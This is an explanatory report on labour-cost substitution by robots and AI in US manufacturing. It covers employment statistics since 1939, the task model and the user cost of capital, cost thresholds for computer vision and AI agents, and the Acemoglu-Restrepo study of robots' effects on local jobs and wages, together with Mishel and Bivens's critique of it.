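# Labour-cost substitution by AI and automation, and manufacturing employment in the United States

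## Factory jobs, robots and AI: the background

Labour-cost substitution means replacing paid human work with a machine or software to produce the same output for less money. American factories have done this for a long time, and it is newer in offices, where software can now read and write well enough to do part of the work. Factories in the United States have almost seven million fewer jobs than in 1979 but produce more. Many people blame robots for the lost jobs and expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cut office jobs in the same way. The evidence for either belief is easy to misread, partly because people use the same words for different events.

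In a plant that builds truck bodies, welders join panels along the same seams all day. An industrial robot, meaning a reprogrammable, multi-axis machine that works automatically, can carry a torch along those seams. If the robot costs less per good weld than the welders do, the plant has a reason to buy it. The Congressional Research Service's *Job Creation in the Manufacturing Revival* (2019) gives truck-body welding and lifting plastic parts out of a moulding machine as examples of routine factory work that has proved open to automation.

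An online retailer might pay people to answer messages about late parcels and refunds. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can read a message, look up the order and write the answer. The retailer then pays for computing instead of employees' time, though it still needs someone to handle the messages the model gets wrong.

A robot or AI system takes over a task, but a job usually contains several. A welder also fits panels and checks finished seams, for example, and someone who answers customer messages also handles problems that fit no standard category.

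### From exposure to job loss

Exposure is a score for how far a technology could affect the tasks of an occupation, industry or place. Adoption, which exposure does not measure, is a firm's actual use of the technology. Welders at a small workshop that makes a different bracket every week may have the same exposure score as those at the truck plant, but the workshop may never buy a robot arm because reprogramming it for each order would cost as much as the arm saved. The Bloomberg columnist Thomas Black makes this point about small businesses generally, noting that robots are expensive and need programming and maintenance.

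A firm can also use AI to make workers more productive without handing their tasks over to it, which economists call complementary use. The retailer might have the model suggest replies that its staff then correct and send. The same software becomes a substitute once the retailer lets it send replies that no employee has read. If a survey's only question is whether firms use AI, its results will not show this change.

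When a machine takes over a task, the effect on employment also depends on whether output grows and new tasks appear. Suppose ten welders spend 60% of their hours on seams that a robot arm can weld. If the plant makes the same number of truck bodies, the remaining work needs only four of them. This fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks is called the displacement effect. But cheaper welding may let the plant lower its price and sell more, and people still have to fit and check every extra truck body. This rise in demand for labour when automation lowers costs and output grows is called the productivity effect. To bring back all ten welders this way alone, sales would have to reach two and a half times their original level, which is unlikely when only one step in building a truck has become cheaper. New tasks, such as programming the arm and working out why it has stopped,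 may make up some of the difference. The rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines is called the reinstatement effect.

Even when the net effect on jobs is negative, the plant may cut its workforce by not replacing people who retire, without laying anyone off. The jobs may instead be lost at a rival that kept its welders and lost the order.

Finally, jobs can disappear without automation, so job losses alone are not a reliable measure of it. Clothing manufacture has proved difficult to automate. Yet US employment in the industry fell from 1.3 million in 1980 to 108,000 by 2019 as imports from low-wage countries replaced domestic production, according to the Congressional Research Service.

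### What the machines do, and when they arrived

Industrial robots repeat programmed movements with great precision to weld, paint, and load and unload other machines. General Motors put the first one to work in 1961 at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot metal castings. Car makers began to install robots in large numbers in the 1980s, and other industries followed more slowly. Factory automation also included computers. In *What happened to U.S. manufacturing?* (2024), the economist Kyle Handley cites research finding that the share of manufacturing plants buying computers rose from about 10 percent in 1987 to more than 60 percent in 2002.

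Offices adopted language models much later. Some firms used early versions in customer service and software before 2022, but widespread use began only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. These models work on text, computer code and images, so their direct effect is on desk work, including desk work at manufacturing companies.

Physical AI, the newest of these technologies, refers to learned models that control robots and are meant to generalise across tasks, objects and surroundings. An ordinary industrial robot follows a fixed program and stops or fails if a part is in the wrong place. Parts of physical AI are already routine. Cameras and sensors let robots tell objects apart, machine learning has made robots easier to program, and, as Black reports, mobile robots that carry pallets and bins are now common in warehouses. Black still describes a general-purpose robot that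 takes simple instructions and moves from one job to another as the industry's "holy grail". US factories began trials of such machines only recently; BMW's plant in South Carolina tested a humanoid robot in 2024.

Language models had no part in the long decline in factory employment, which reached its low point in 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT. They may affect factory jobs from now on.

### The employment record since 1939

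The monthly factory employment series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that measures employment and prices, begins in January 1939 at 9.1 million jobs. Over the next forty years the number rose unevenly, falling in recessions and recovering afterward. Manufacturers added 4 million jobs in the expansion from 1961 to 1969 alone, and factory employment peaked at 19.6 million in June 1979.

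Factory employment fell in each of the five recessions between 1979 and 2019, and it no longer recovered fully afterwards. The decline was slow for two decades, and in January 2000 factories still had 17.3 million jobs, 12 percent below the peak. Over the next ten years they lost 5.8 million, a third of those jobs, and employment reached a low of 11.5 million in February 2010. Nearly three quarters of the fall from peak to low happened in that decade.

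US manufacturers shed about 2.1 million jobs between the two recessions of the 2000s, while the economy was expanding. Factory employment fell from 15.8 million in November 2001, when the first recession ended, to 13.7 million in December 2007, when the second began. The earlier record gave little reason to expect such a loss during an expansion, and the recessions alone do not explain the decade's decline in factory jobs. The causes, which include imports from China and automation, are still in dispute.

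Factories have regained about one in five of the jobs they lost between 2000 and 2010. Factory employment averaged 12.9 million in 2023, according to *All Employees, Manufacturing*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes on FRED. It was 12.7 million in October 2026, according to preliminary BLS figures, and rose by 13,000 in November (Smith, 2026, *November Jobs Report*).

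Manufacturing's share of employment began to fall much earlier than the number of factory jobs did. Outside the Second World War, the share peaked in May 1953, at 32 percent of all nonfarm jobs. Factories added 3.2 million jobs between then and June 1979, but their share shrank because the rest of the economy was hiring faster. In October 2026 the share was 8.0 percent. Some authors leave out government employment, which gives higher figures. Handley puts manufacturing at 25 percent of private jobs in 1979, and the equivalent for October 2026 is 9.3 percent. On either measure, a falling share is weak evidence that anyone lost a factory job, since the share also fell while factories were adding jobs.

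### Output over the same years

Factory output did not fall with employment, so closures alone do not explain the lost jobs. Handley tracks real value added per worker, which is the value factories add to the materials they buy, adjusted for inflation and divided by the number of people they employ. It has risen almost continuously since 1947, both while jobs grew before 1979 and while they declined afterwards, though growth has slowed somewhat in the last decade.

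Steel is the extreme case. Employment in American steelmaking fell from nearly 399,000 in 1980 to 82,800 in 2018, while output rose 14 percent, so each worker made about five and a half times as much steel. In the paper industry, output settled about 20 percent below its late-1990s level because demand fell, and employment fell by 40 percent. Some of those jobs would have been lost even without better machines.

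In manufacturing as a whole, employment fell steeply after 2000 while production grew very slowly. *The fall of employment in the manufacturing sector* (Hernandez, 2018), a summary of outside research, reports that output in 2018 was at least 5 percent above its 2000 level. Employment in mid-2019 was 26 percent lower than in January 2000. Together, these figures imply that output per worker rose by roughly two fifths. If production had risen by as much, factories would have needed about as many people as in 2000. Rising productivity can therefore account for the missing jobs only alongside an explanation of why factories did not sell much more.

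The pattern changed again after the recession of 2007 to 2009. From June 2009 to the middle of 2019, output rose by 24 percent and employment by 10 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of the growth in output came before the end of 2014. In 2017 and 2018 manufacturers added jobs about as fast as they added output, so output per worker grew little, if at all. Widespread new automation should have made output grow faster than employment.

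Output per worker is an imperfect guide to automation because it depends on who counts as a factory worker. Government statisticians classify a workplace by its main activity, so everyone on a factory's payroll is a manufacturing employee. That includes managers, engineers and office staff as well as production workers, the people who make, assemble, inspect or move goods. A temporary worker on the assembly line usually isn't counted, because the staffing agency is the employer. In 2018 agencies employed 23 percent of all team assemblers, the line workers of factories and warehouses. When a plant replaces its own assemblers with agency staff, measured factory employment falls and measured output per worker rises, even without any automation.

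### Where the figures come from

Most of the employment figures above come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly payroll survey (the Current Employment Statistics). The bureau asks roughly 119,000 businesses and government agencies, with some 622,000 worksites, how many people were on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month (*The Employment Situation*, 2026). The survey counts jobs, so a person with two employers is counted twice, and it excludes self-employed people whose businesses are unincorporated. New firms take time to enter the sample, and until they do, the bureau estimates their hiring with a statistical model.

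The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages is slower than the payroll survey but much closer to complete. It is based mainly on the tax records that nearly all employers must file for state unemployment insurance. Once a year the bureau resets the payroll survey to match this count, a step known as benchmarking. The figures for 2026 are based on the count for March 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), estimated that the survey had overstated factory employment in March 2026 by 67,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent. The final revision will enter the official series in February 2027. Subtracting 67,000 from the October figure would leave about 12.6 million jobs and barely change the share. A revision of that size is trivial in a long record but can matter a good deal to an argument about a single year.

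ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers, publishes its own estimates of private employment from its clients' records. Researchers can use these estimates to check the official BLS figures, and the two sometimes disagree. In *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, the economist Menzie Chinn (2026) found that ADP's series was essentially flat over months in which the BLS reported rising factory employment. ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, so a disagreement does not by itself show which series is wrong. Researchers can also use ADP's records to follow individual workers over time, which they cannot do with the monthly payroll survey.

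The standard source of data on robots is the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, which collects sales figures from robot makers and sorts them by country and by the buyer's industry. This report measures robot density as the number of robots in operation per thousand workers, while the federation's own tables use ten thousand. The federation assumes that each robot works for twelve years, because it does not observe when factories scrap them. It counts an arm that welds car doors and an arm that packs biscuits as one robot each, regardless of what they cost or how many people used to do the work. The count excludes software, so figures on the use of language models have to come from surveys of firms and data on their spending.

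## How a firm chooses between a worker and a machine

A manufacturer considering a robot arm has to compare an hourly wage with the price of a machine, most of which it pays up front. Economists usually make this comparison one task at a time. The standard framework is Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's task model. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) sets it out in compact form.

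### The task model

Making a product takes many tasks, and in the model either a worker or a machine can do each one. The firm picks whichever costs less per unit of output. A worker's cost per unit is the hourly wage, including benefits and payroll taxes, divided by output per hour. An operator who costs $45 an hour and finishes 15 parts an hour costs $3 a part. A machine that costs $35 an hour to own and run can replace the operator if it finishes 12 parts an hour, because each part then costs about $2.92 even though the machine is slower. At 11 parts an hour, each part costs about $3.18, so the machine isn't worth buying despite its lower hourly cost.

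Acemoglu and colleagues order tasks from those at which machines do best relative to people to those at which they do worst. At some point in this order, using a machine costs the same as using a worker. Firms give every task before that point to machines and every task after it to workers. When wages rise, or machines become cheaper or faster, the point moves and firms give more tasks to machines. Cheaper machines also lead firms to use more of them in tasks that are already automated. This displaces no workers and can raise demand for the people who do the remaining tasks. A tax cut on equipment leads firms both to automate more tasks and to use more machines in those already automated, so its effect on jobs is hard to predict from the theory alone.

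Exposure scores don't account for whether a machine costs less than a worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) noted in *Robots and jobs* that estimates of the share of jobs at risk in rich countries ranged from 9 to 57 percent, and that actual replacement would depend on what automation costs and how wages respond. If displaced workers accept lower pay, employing people becomes cheaper and some machines are no longer worth buying.

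### What a machine costs per year

To set a machine against a wage, the firm has to turn its price into a yearly figure. Economists call this the user cost of capital, meaning what a machine costs its owner per year, counting financing, wear and tax. Tresch (2008), in *Public Sector Economics Example Bank*, gives a simple case without tax. A firm buys a machine for $100,000. The money could have earned 5 percent elsewhere, and the machine loses 20 percent of its initial value each year, so it has to earn $25,000 a year to be worth having. With tax and upkeep, the formula becomes:

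*User cost = price × (r + d) × (1 − tz) / (1 − t) + upkeep*

Here r is the financing rate, d is depreciation as a share of the price, t is the tax rate on profits, and z is the present value of the tax write-offs the firm gets for each dollar it spends. JHU Econ's *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* derives a similar formula, with an investment tax credit in place of the write-offs.

Because the firm pays tax on what the machine earns, it needs higher earnings before tax to cover the same cost, so the formula divides by 1 − t. The write-offs return tz of every dollar spent on the machine, which lowers its effective purchase price (Summers 1987, *Investment Incentives and the Discounting of Depreciation Allowances*). If the firm can write off the whole price immediately, z equals 1 and the tax terms cancel. The machine then gets the same treatment as wages, which the firm deducts in the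 year it pays them. If the firm has to spread the write-offs over several years, z is lower and the machine costs more. With a tax rate of 20 percent and a z of 0.8, the part of the user cost that depends on the price is 5 percent higher than with an immediate write-off.

### A robot cell, with illustrative figures

Suppose a plant can buy a robot cell (the arm with its tooling, safety fencing and controls) for $400,000. It expects to use the cell for eight years and pays 8 percent interest. Ignoring tax, equal yearly payments that cover the price and interest are about $70,000 each, or 17.4 percent of the price. In the formula's terms, 8 percentage points of that are financing and 9.4 are depreciation. Upkeep and a technician's time add another $70,000 a year, so the cell costs $140,000 a year, compared with $90,000 for an operator.

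On a single shift, the cell replaces one operator, and the plant would lose $50,000 a year by buying it. On two shifts, it replaces two operators and saves $40,000 a year. The yearly payments on the cell are the same however long it runs, so its hourly cost falls from $70 at 2,000 hours a year to $35 at 4,000 hours. An operator costs $45 an hour in both cases.

Other changes also move the threshold. Each row below changes the two-shift case in one respect.

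| Case | Cell, per year | Operators, per year | Saving from the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shifts, two operators | $140,000 | $180,000 | $40,000 |
| Operators cost $65,000 each | $140,000 | $130,000 | −$10,000 |
| Installation costs $250,000 more | $183,000 | $180,000 | −$3,000 |
| Plant drops the product after four years | $191,000 | $180,000 | −$11,000 |
| Financing costs 15 percent | $159,000 | $180,000 | $21,000 |
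| Third shift, with upkeep half as high again | $175,000 | $270,000 | $95,000 |

The investment would still be worthwhile if the plant's interest rate nearly doubled, but not if the plant lost its second shift. The plant also has to be sure that the product will stay in production, because a cell engineered around one part may have little resale value. It makes the expected saving only if it can do without both operators, and its wage bill will not fall if someone still has to stand by the cell on each shift to load parts.

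Installation matters more than the small loss in its row suggests. Integration, the work of fitting a robot into a particular production line, includes designing grippers and fixtures, programming the arm and testing the result. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) cites research that found deployment cost and integration time to be major barriers relative to hardware cost. A cheaper arm therefore moves the threshold less than its price implies. Physical AI could move it further, since a robot that could handle new parts without reprogramming would save on integration and could stay useful after a product changes. The paper still describes this as a promise of the technology.

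### Automation that displaces workers and saves little

Installing the cell eliminates two operators' jobs whether the plant saves $40,000 a year or $400. This displacement effect doesn't depend on the saving, but the productivity effect does. A cell that cost $60,000 a year would save $120,000, which might pay for a substantial price cut, while one that cost $175,000 would save only $5,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that saves this little "so-so automation". Some of it is unavoidable in their model, because the last task that firms automate is always one in which the machine and the worker cost nearly the same.

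A firm gains from automating a task even if the saving is small, but society may lose if the tax system makes workers look more expensive relative to machines than they really are. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that US taxes do this. In their calibration to the tax rates of the 2010s, welfare would be highest if firms automated only those tasks where the switch cut unit costs by more than 10.15 percent, and employment would be 1.14 percent higher. The precision of the cutoff is misleading, because it depends on assumptions about how strongly the supply of labour and capital responds to taxes. If taxes on labour and capital were at their optimal levels, their basic model would give no reason to discourage automation.

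New tasks join the line at the end where people have the advantage. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, show that in their model this reinstatement effect always raises demand for labour. But a plant's decision to buy a robot does not ensure that new tasks will appear. The robot cell may create a technician's job, as in the example, but the plant has already counted that cost and still expects to spend less on people than before. Enough new tasks to offset displacement would mostly have to come from elsewhere, such as new products.

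### When automation raises employment

Whether the productivity effect can outweigh displacement depends on how much sales rise when the price falls. Suppose automation cuts the labour in each unit of output by 20 percent. Output must then grow by 25 percent to keep the same number of people at work, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If labour makes up half of unit cost, the firm saves 10 percent of that cost, and the cost of the machine might offset 2 percentage points of the saving. Even if the firm passes on all of the remaining saving to buyers, the price falls by only 8 percent.

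Sales would have to rise 25 percent in response to an 8 percent price cut, which requires a price elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent fall in price) of about 3. A single plant may achieve this by taking orders from competitors, but it is much harder for a whole industry, which has to find new buyers or persuade existing ones to buy more.

The condition is easier to meet if prices fall as fast as labour per unit. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, models that case by treating labour as the only cost, so that any elasticity above 1 raises employment. American cotton textiles met the condition for a long time. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment in the industry grew rapidly. Later, the number of production workers in mills that wove broad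 fabrics from cotton and man-made fibres fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of the later losses.

Bessen attributes the reversal to changes in demand for cloth. When cloth was expensive, many people had unmet needs for it, and each fall in price brought in new uses. People will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but will buy draperies only when cloth is cheap. Once most of these needs were met, further price cuts sold little extra cloth. Employment in steel and cars also rose and then fell. The pattern is evidence against a general rule that automation destroys jobs in the industry that adopts it. It is less reassuring about mature factory products. It also comes from technologies that mostly made workers more productive, and Bessen's model leaves out cases where a machine replaces labour completely.

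### Computer vision as a test of the threshold

Firms seldom publish the automation projects they reject, so the threshold is hard to observe. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated it for computer vision, software that interprets images, using wages and computing prices from 2022 and 2023. From the Labor Department's O*NET database, which lists the tasks of each occupation, they picked out 414 tasks that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products at the end of an assembly line. They surveyed people familiar with each task to find out how accurately it had to be done. They then estimated the cost of building and running a system that accurate for five years, and compared it with five years of pay for the same work.

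Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients makes up about 6 percent of a baker's duties, so a camera that did it perfectly would save about $14,000 a year in wages. They estimate that a system would cost $1.765 million to build and nearly $243,000 a year to maintain. Even counting savings on benefits as well as wages, a single firm would need roughly 150 bakers to cover the engineering costs.

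Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of pay in US non-farm businesses. Firms would have found it cheaper to automate the work behind 23 percent of that pay, or 0.4 percent of all pay. About 36 percent of jobs included at least one vision task, and 8 percent included at least one that was worth automating.

The weakest part of the estimate is the cost of building a system. The study takes this figure from a single project, which forecast a time series and did not involve images, and applies it to every task. The result depends on it less than one might expect. Cutting engineering costs by four fifths, or changing any other single cost assumption within the range tested, raised the share to 33 percent at most. Even with free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, it reached 49 percent. Many vision tasks take up a few percent of the time of a few people in a small firm, so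 almost any fixed cost would exceed the savings from automating them.

Falling costs would spread automation gradually. Svanberg and colleagues simulated its spread from 2022 onward for vision tasks, meaning those that computer vision could do. Half of the pay for these tasks would be worth automating by 2026 if system costs fell 50 percent a year, but the share would still be below half in 2042 if costs fell 10 percent a year. Sharing systems between firms would make a bigger difference. If one system could do each task for the whole economy, 88 percent of the pay for vision tasks would have been worth automating at the costs of the time, and sharing within an industry would have achieved most of that. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sharing would spread quickly, because a vendor would have to win over thousands of firms, obtain data that they might not want to release, and build a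 system that worked in all of them.

The 2024 study assumed that a firm automates a task fully or not at all. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping research team, models a firm that can also automate part of a task. Each further gain in accuracy costs more, so the firm may buy a moderately accurate system and leave the uncertain cases to people. In the model, a small system that sorts images into two classes replaces about 80 percent of the labour, and a larger one replaces 91 percent. With 500 classes, the small system replaces 35 percent and the larger one 75 percent.

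The new estimate is that 10.8 percent of exposed pay is worth automating when each firm builds its own system, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. The drop from 23 percent reflects a different model and does not show that AI became less attractive. The figure rises to 96.7 percent if firms share systems within narrow industry groups, and to 99.6 percent if they share them across the economy. Vision tasks are a small part of most jobs, so 99.6 percent of exposed pay is still less than 4 percent of all US pay.

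Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the lasting outcome, not just a step toward full automation. Their results support this for firms that build their own systems, but in the economy-wide case full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 percent. In the model, partial automation looks durable mainly while systems remain expensive to share.

### Language models and the cost of checking

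Firms mostly rent language models from companies that sell the same model to many customers. The vendor pays to train the model and each customer pays to use it, which is close to the shared case in the vision studies. A customer may still have to connect the model to the customer's own records and software, but the running cost can be very low.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people with AI agents, language models that use other software to carry out a task in several steps. The human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent cost $0.94 using GPT-4o and $2.39 using Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.6 percent less time.

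OpenAI reported an even larger gap on *GDPval* (2025), its benchmark of 1,320 tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), leading models did the tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. In blind comparisons on 220 of the tasks, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's 47.6 percent of the time. The cost figure covers only the charge for using the model and excludes the time people would spend overseeing its work, which could be considerable because roughly half the results fell short of the expert's.

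Suppose a person checks every result from the $2.39 agent and redoes the bad ones at the worker's full cost of $24.79. If the agent gets half the tasks right and checking costs a fifth as much as doing the work, the total is just under $20 per task, a saving of about 20 percent instead of the 90 percent possible without checking or rework. If checking costs two fifths as much, the saving almost disappears. But if the agent gets nine tasks in ten right and checking costs a fifth as much, the total falls below $10. In each case, making the agent free would save only another $2.39 per task, so greater reliability or quicker checking matters far more than a lower price.

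Research on AI agents has begun to count these costs. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, separates the cost of running an agent from the return on deploying it, which also depends on the effort people spend describing, checking and revising the work. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that an agent that costs less per run can cost more overall if it causes more rework.

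Model charges are also no longer always small, because agents now take on much longer tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested models on extended AI research and development work in June and July 2026. The average charge per task ranged from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7, which had the best score at 0.790. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50, so a firm that chose Claude Opus 4.7 instead would have paid more than five times as much for a slightly better result. The study did not price the same work done by people, so it cannot show how far below a human wage these charges are.

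The cost of the human worker is often an estimate too. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents on work from real businesses, multiplies an hourly wage by 1.3 to cover benefits, and then by the hours a professional would need. A language model first estimates those hours, and experts correct the estimate. Any remaining error in the hours causes an error in the apparent saving.

Undetected mistakes are harder to price. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) adds the risks of unreliable work, broken rules and damaged reputation to the cost of using AI, and adds errors, absence and turnover to the cost of employing people. The model is theoretical and does not estimate the size of these risks, but it explains why two firms with the same wages and the same software available could choose differently.

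*UpBench* (2025), a benchmark built on real freelance jobs, offers a framework that bases the choice on the value of a successful result. AI alone is best for low-value tasks, AI with human help for more valuable ones, and a person alone where failure would be very costly. If, for example, human help raises the chance of success from 50 to 90 percent and adds $20 to the cost, it is worth paying for when a correct result is worth more than $50. A retailer might let a model answer a question about a late parcel unaided, but pay someone to check the model's reply to a customer who is threatening to sue.

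## What industrial robots did to local employment and wages

Managers who install a robot cell know how many operators it replaced, but they can't easily tell whether a rival lost orders or local shops lost customers as a result. To capture these wider effects, economists compare whole local labour markets. In the best-known study of this kind, *Robots and Jobs* (published in 2020, after a 2017 working paper), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the US employment-to-population ratio (the share of people who have a job) by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Economists still disagree about how far to trust the national figure, and newer data suggest that the effect may not have lasted.

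### How exposure works in the study

The robot data come by country and industry, with no breakdown by town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to infer where the robots went. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most residents both live and work. They then calculated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries:

*Exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs × growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry)*

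If car makers add 50 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, a zone with 10 percent of its jobs in car making has an exposure of 5 robots per thousand workers, and a zone with 1 percent has an exposure of 0.5. A zone can have either level of exposure even if no plant there bought a robot. As a partial check, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that companies that install and program robots were more common in zones with high exposure.

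Before adding up the industries, they subtract the robots each one would have needed to keep pace with its output. If an industry starts with 10 robots per thousand workers and its output grows by 20 percent, the first 2 extra robots per thousand workers don't count. The correction makes little difference because most industries had few robots in 1993.

### Why European robots stand in for American ones

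American robot purchases may respond to the same events that change employment. For example, car makers might buy robots because unions have pushed up wages, and a recession in Detroit would affect both hiring and investment. A simple comparison of robots and jobs would mix the effect of robots with the effects of these events.

Acemoglu and Restrepo dealt with this by using an instrument, a variable that predicts American robot growth but that American conditions should not influence. They chose robot growth in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its experience might be a poor guide. They combined the European figures with each zone's industry mix in 1970, before robots had spread, to predict the zone's exposure to American robots. They then related changes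 in employment and wages to the predicted exposure alone.

This approach works if industries on both sides of the Atlantic bought robots because the technology had improved, but not if something else, such as foreign competition, pushed the same industries in both places to automate.

The robot data cover 1993 to 2007, and the employment and wage data cover 1990 to 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo ended their main study in 2007 to exclude the recession that followed. Over those years the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. In a commuting zone with one more robot per thousand workers, the employment-to-population ratio fell by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages fell by 0.77 percent, relative to other zones.

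### Earlier trends, Chinese imports and other capital

Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether places that make cars or metal parts were already in decline before robots were introduced. They found no significant link between a commuting zone's later exposure to robots and its changes in employment or wages from 1970 to 1990. Controlling for those earlier changes hardly altered the main estimates.

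Chinese imports are another possible explanation, since they also reduced factory employment in these years. But within manufacturing, the industries that added the most robots tended to have smaller increases in Chinese imports. When Acemoglu and Restrepo related employment directly to the European measure, the effect was −0.43 points before they controlled for Chinese imports and for routine jobs, and −0.45 points after.

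They also tested whether heavy investment in general, rather than robots, explained the job losses. Employment and wages were unchanged or slightly higher in zones whose industries increased their total capital or information technology (IT) more, and accounting for this growth hardly changed the estimated effect of robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's results are sensitive to how they treat textiles, clothing, paper and printing. These industries used few robots but were shrinking for other reasons, so their job losses can make the losses in places that used robots harder to detect. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for these industries' share of local jobs. Without that control, the estimated effect on employment is about 30 percent smaller, though still negative.

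Most of the lost jobs were outside factories, and manufacturing accounts for only 0.16 points of the 0.45-point fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the rest to construction, retail and personal services, where demand fell because local people had less to spend. Their estimate of the jobs lost to robots is therefore much larger than the number of factory workers robots replaced.

### From local losses to a national figure

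A comparison between zones misses any effect that all zones share. If robots make cars cheaper, people in zones without robots also save money on cars and spend it on other things, which creates jobs there. The profits may also go to owners who live far from the plant.

To account for these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model in which commuting zones trade with each other. They assumed, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over and that using robots cuts costs by about 30 percent. They then set the remaining parameters so that the model reproduced the local estimates. In the model, the gains to other places offset about half the local effect, which leaves the published national figures of 0.2 percentage points and 0.42 percent.

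One robot per thousand workers amounted to about 120,000 robots in all. The national estimate implies a loss of about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot. The local estimate implies about six jobs lost per robot, but it measures the loss only relative to places with fewer robots.

People still quote the 2017 working paper's range for the national effect as if it were the final result. The two versions compare as follows.

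| Estimate for one more robot per thousand workers | Employment-to-population ratio | Wages | Jobs lost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 working paper, local | −0.37 points | −0.73% | 6.2 |
| 2017 working paper, national | −0.18 to −0.34 points | −0.25% to −0.5% | 3 to 5.6 |
| 2020 article, local | −0.39 points | −0.77% | about 6 |
| 2020 article, national | −0.2 points | −0.42% | 3.3 |

The preferred national estimate in 2017 was the top of the range. The bottom counted only the jobs lost in the industries that used the most robots. By 2020 the preferred estimate had fallen by about two fifths, although the local estimates had barely changed, so almost all of the drop must have come from changes to the model.

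### The critique by Mishel and Bivens

Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens criticized the national figure soon after the working paper appeared, in the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017). They accepted that the local estimates were high in quality, but objected that the national figure comes from a simulation. It assumes that the economy was at full employment in both 1990 and 2007 and that supply and demand alone set wages. They doubted both assumptions and thought the model left out some ways in which automation creates jobs.

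They argued that the figure would be small even if it were right. The highest estimate in the working paper was 670,000 jobs over 17 years, or about 40,000 a year, and the paper's estimate of the effect of trade with China was about three times as large.

In the published article, Acemoglu and Restrepo concede some of this. They advise more caution about the national estimates than the local ones, describe the number of jobs lost so far as limited, and put the local effect of Chinese imports at about two and a half times that of robots. They also found that the national result changed little when they used other plausible values for the model's main parameters.

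That answers doubts about particular numbers, but the model still assumes that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one. Dropping this assumption wouldn't necessarily reduce the estimated harm from robots. As Mishel and Bivens themselves noted, robots may shift income from workers to owners, who save more of it, and the resulting fall in spending could eliminate more jobs.

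The two sides also disagree about what the results for other equipment mean. Mishel and Bivens inferred that automation as a whole had been good for workers, because investment in IT was far larger than investment in robots and was associated with stable or rising employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the same results as evidence that robots are different, since in their theory equipment that doesn't take over people's tasks has no displacement effect. The data can't settle this because they don't separate IT that replaced people from IT that helped them.

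### How much depends on the car industry

About 38 percent of industrial robots were in car making, and a zone's share of jobs in that industry explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure between zones. The car industry's Rotemberg weight, which measures how much an industry contributes to an estimate like this one, is between 50 and 90 percent, depending on the version. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their results may therefore be sensitive to anything else that happened to car-making areas in those years.

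The study measured exposure to robots separately for car making and for other industries. One more robot per thousand workers in car making went with a fall of 0.46 percentage points in the employment-to-population ratio, and one more in other industries with a fall of 0.37 points. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the result doesn't come from the car industry alone. The estimates also held up after controlling for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose car makers compete with American ones.

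The study's 722 commuting zones provide much less evidence than 722 independent observations would, because it has robot data for only 19 industries and zones with similar industries don't provide independent tests. Altindag, El Cheikh Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, applied the same design to 2004 to 2016 and calculated that they had the equivalent of about two independent industries. They warn that the usual margins of error can be misleading in such cases. Acemoglu and Restrepo had recalculated theirs with a method that allows for shocks common to an industry, and found no systematic difference. But that method requires many unrelated industry shocks, and a design dominated by car making doesn't have them.

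### What the robot counts leave out

The robot counts also have gaps. The International Federation of Robotics could not assign about 30 percent of robots to an industry, so Acemoglu and Restrepo allocated them in the same proportions as the rest. American figures by industry begin in 2004 and include Canada and Mexico. To cover the earlier years, they scale up the growth between 2004 and 2007. The instrument does not need this adjustment because it uses European figures, which go back to 1993.

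The counts also cover only robots. Factories that bought robots may have installed new software or monitoring systems at the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledged in 2017 that their estimates might reflect the combined effect of robots and other technologies adopted with them. If so, 3.3 jobs lost per robot would be too high an estimate for robots alone.

### What happened after 2007

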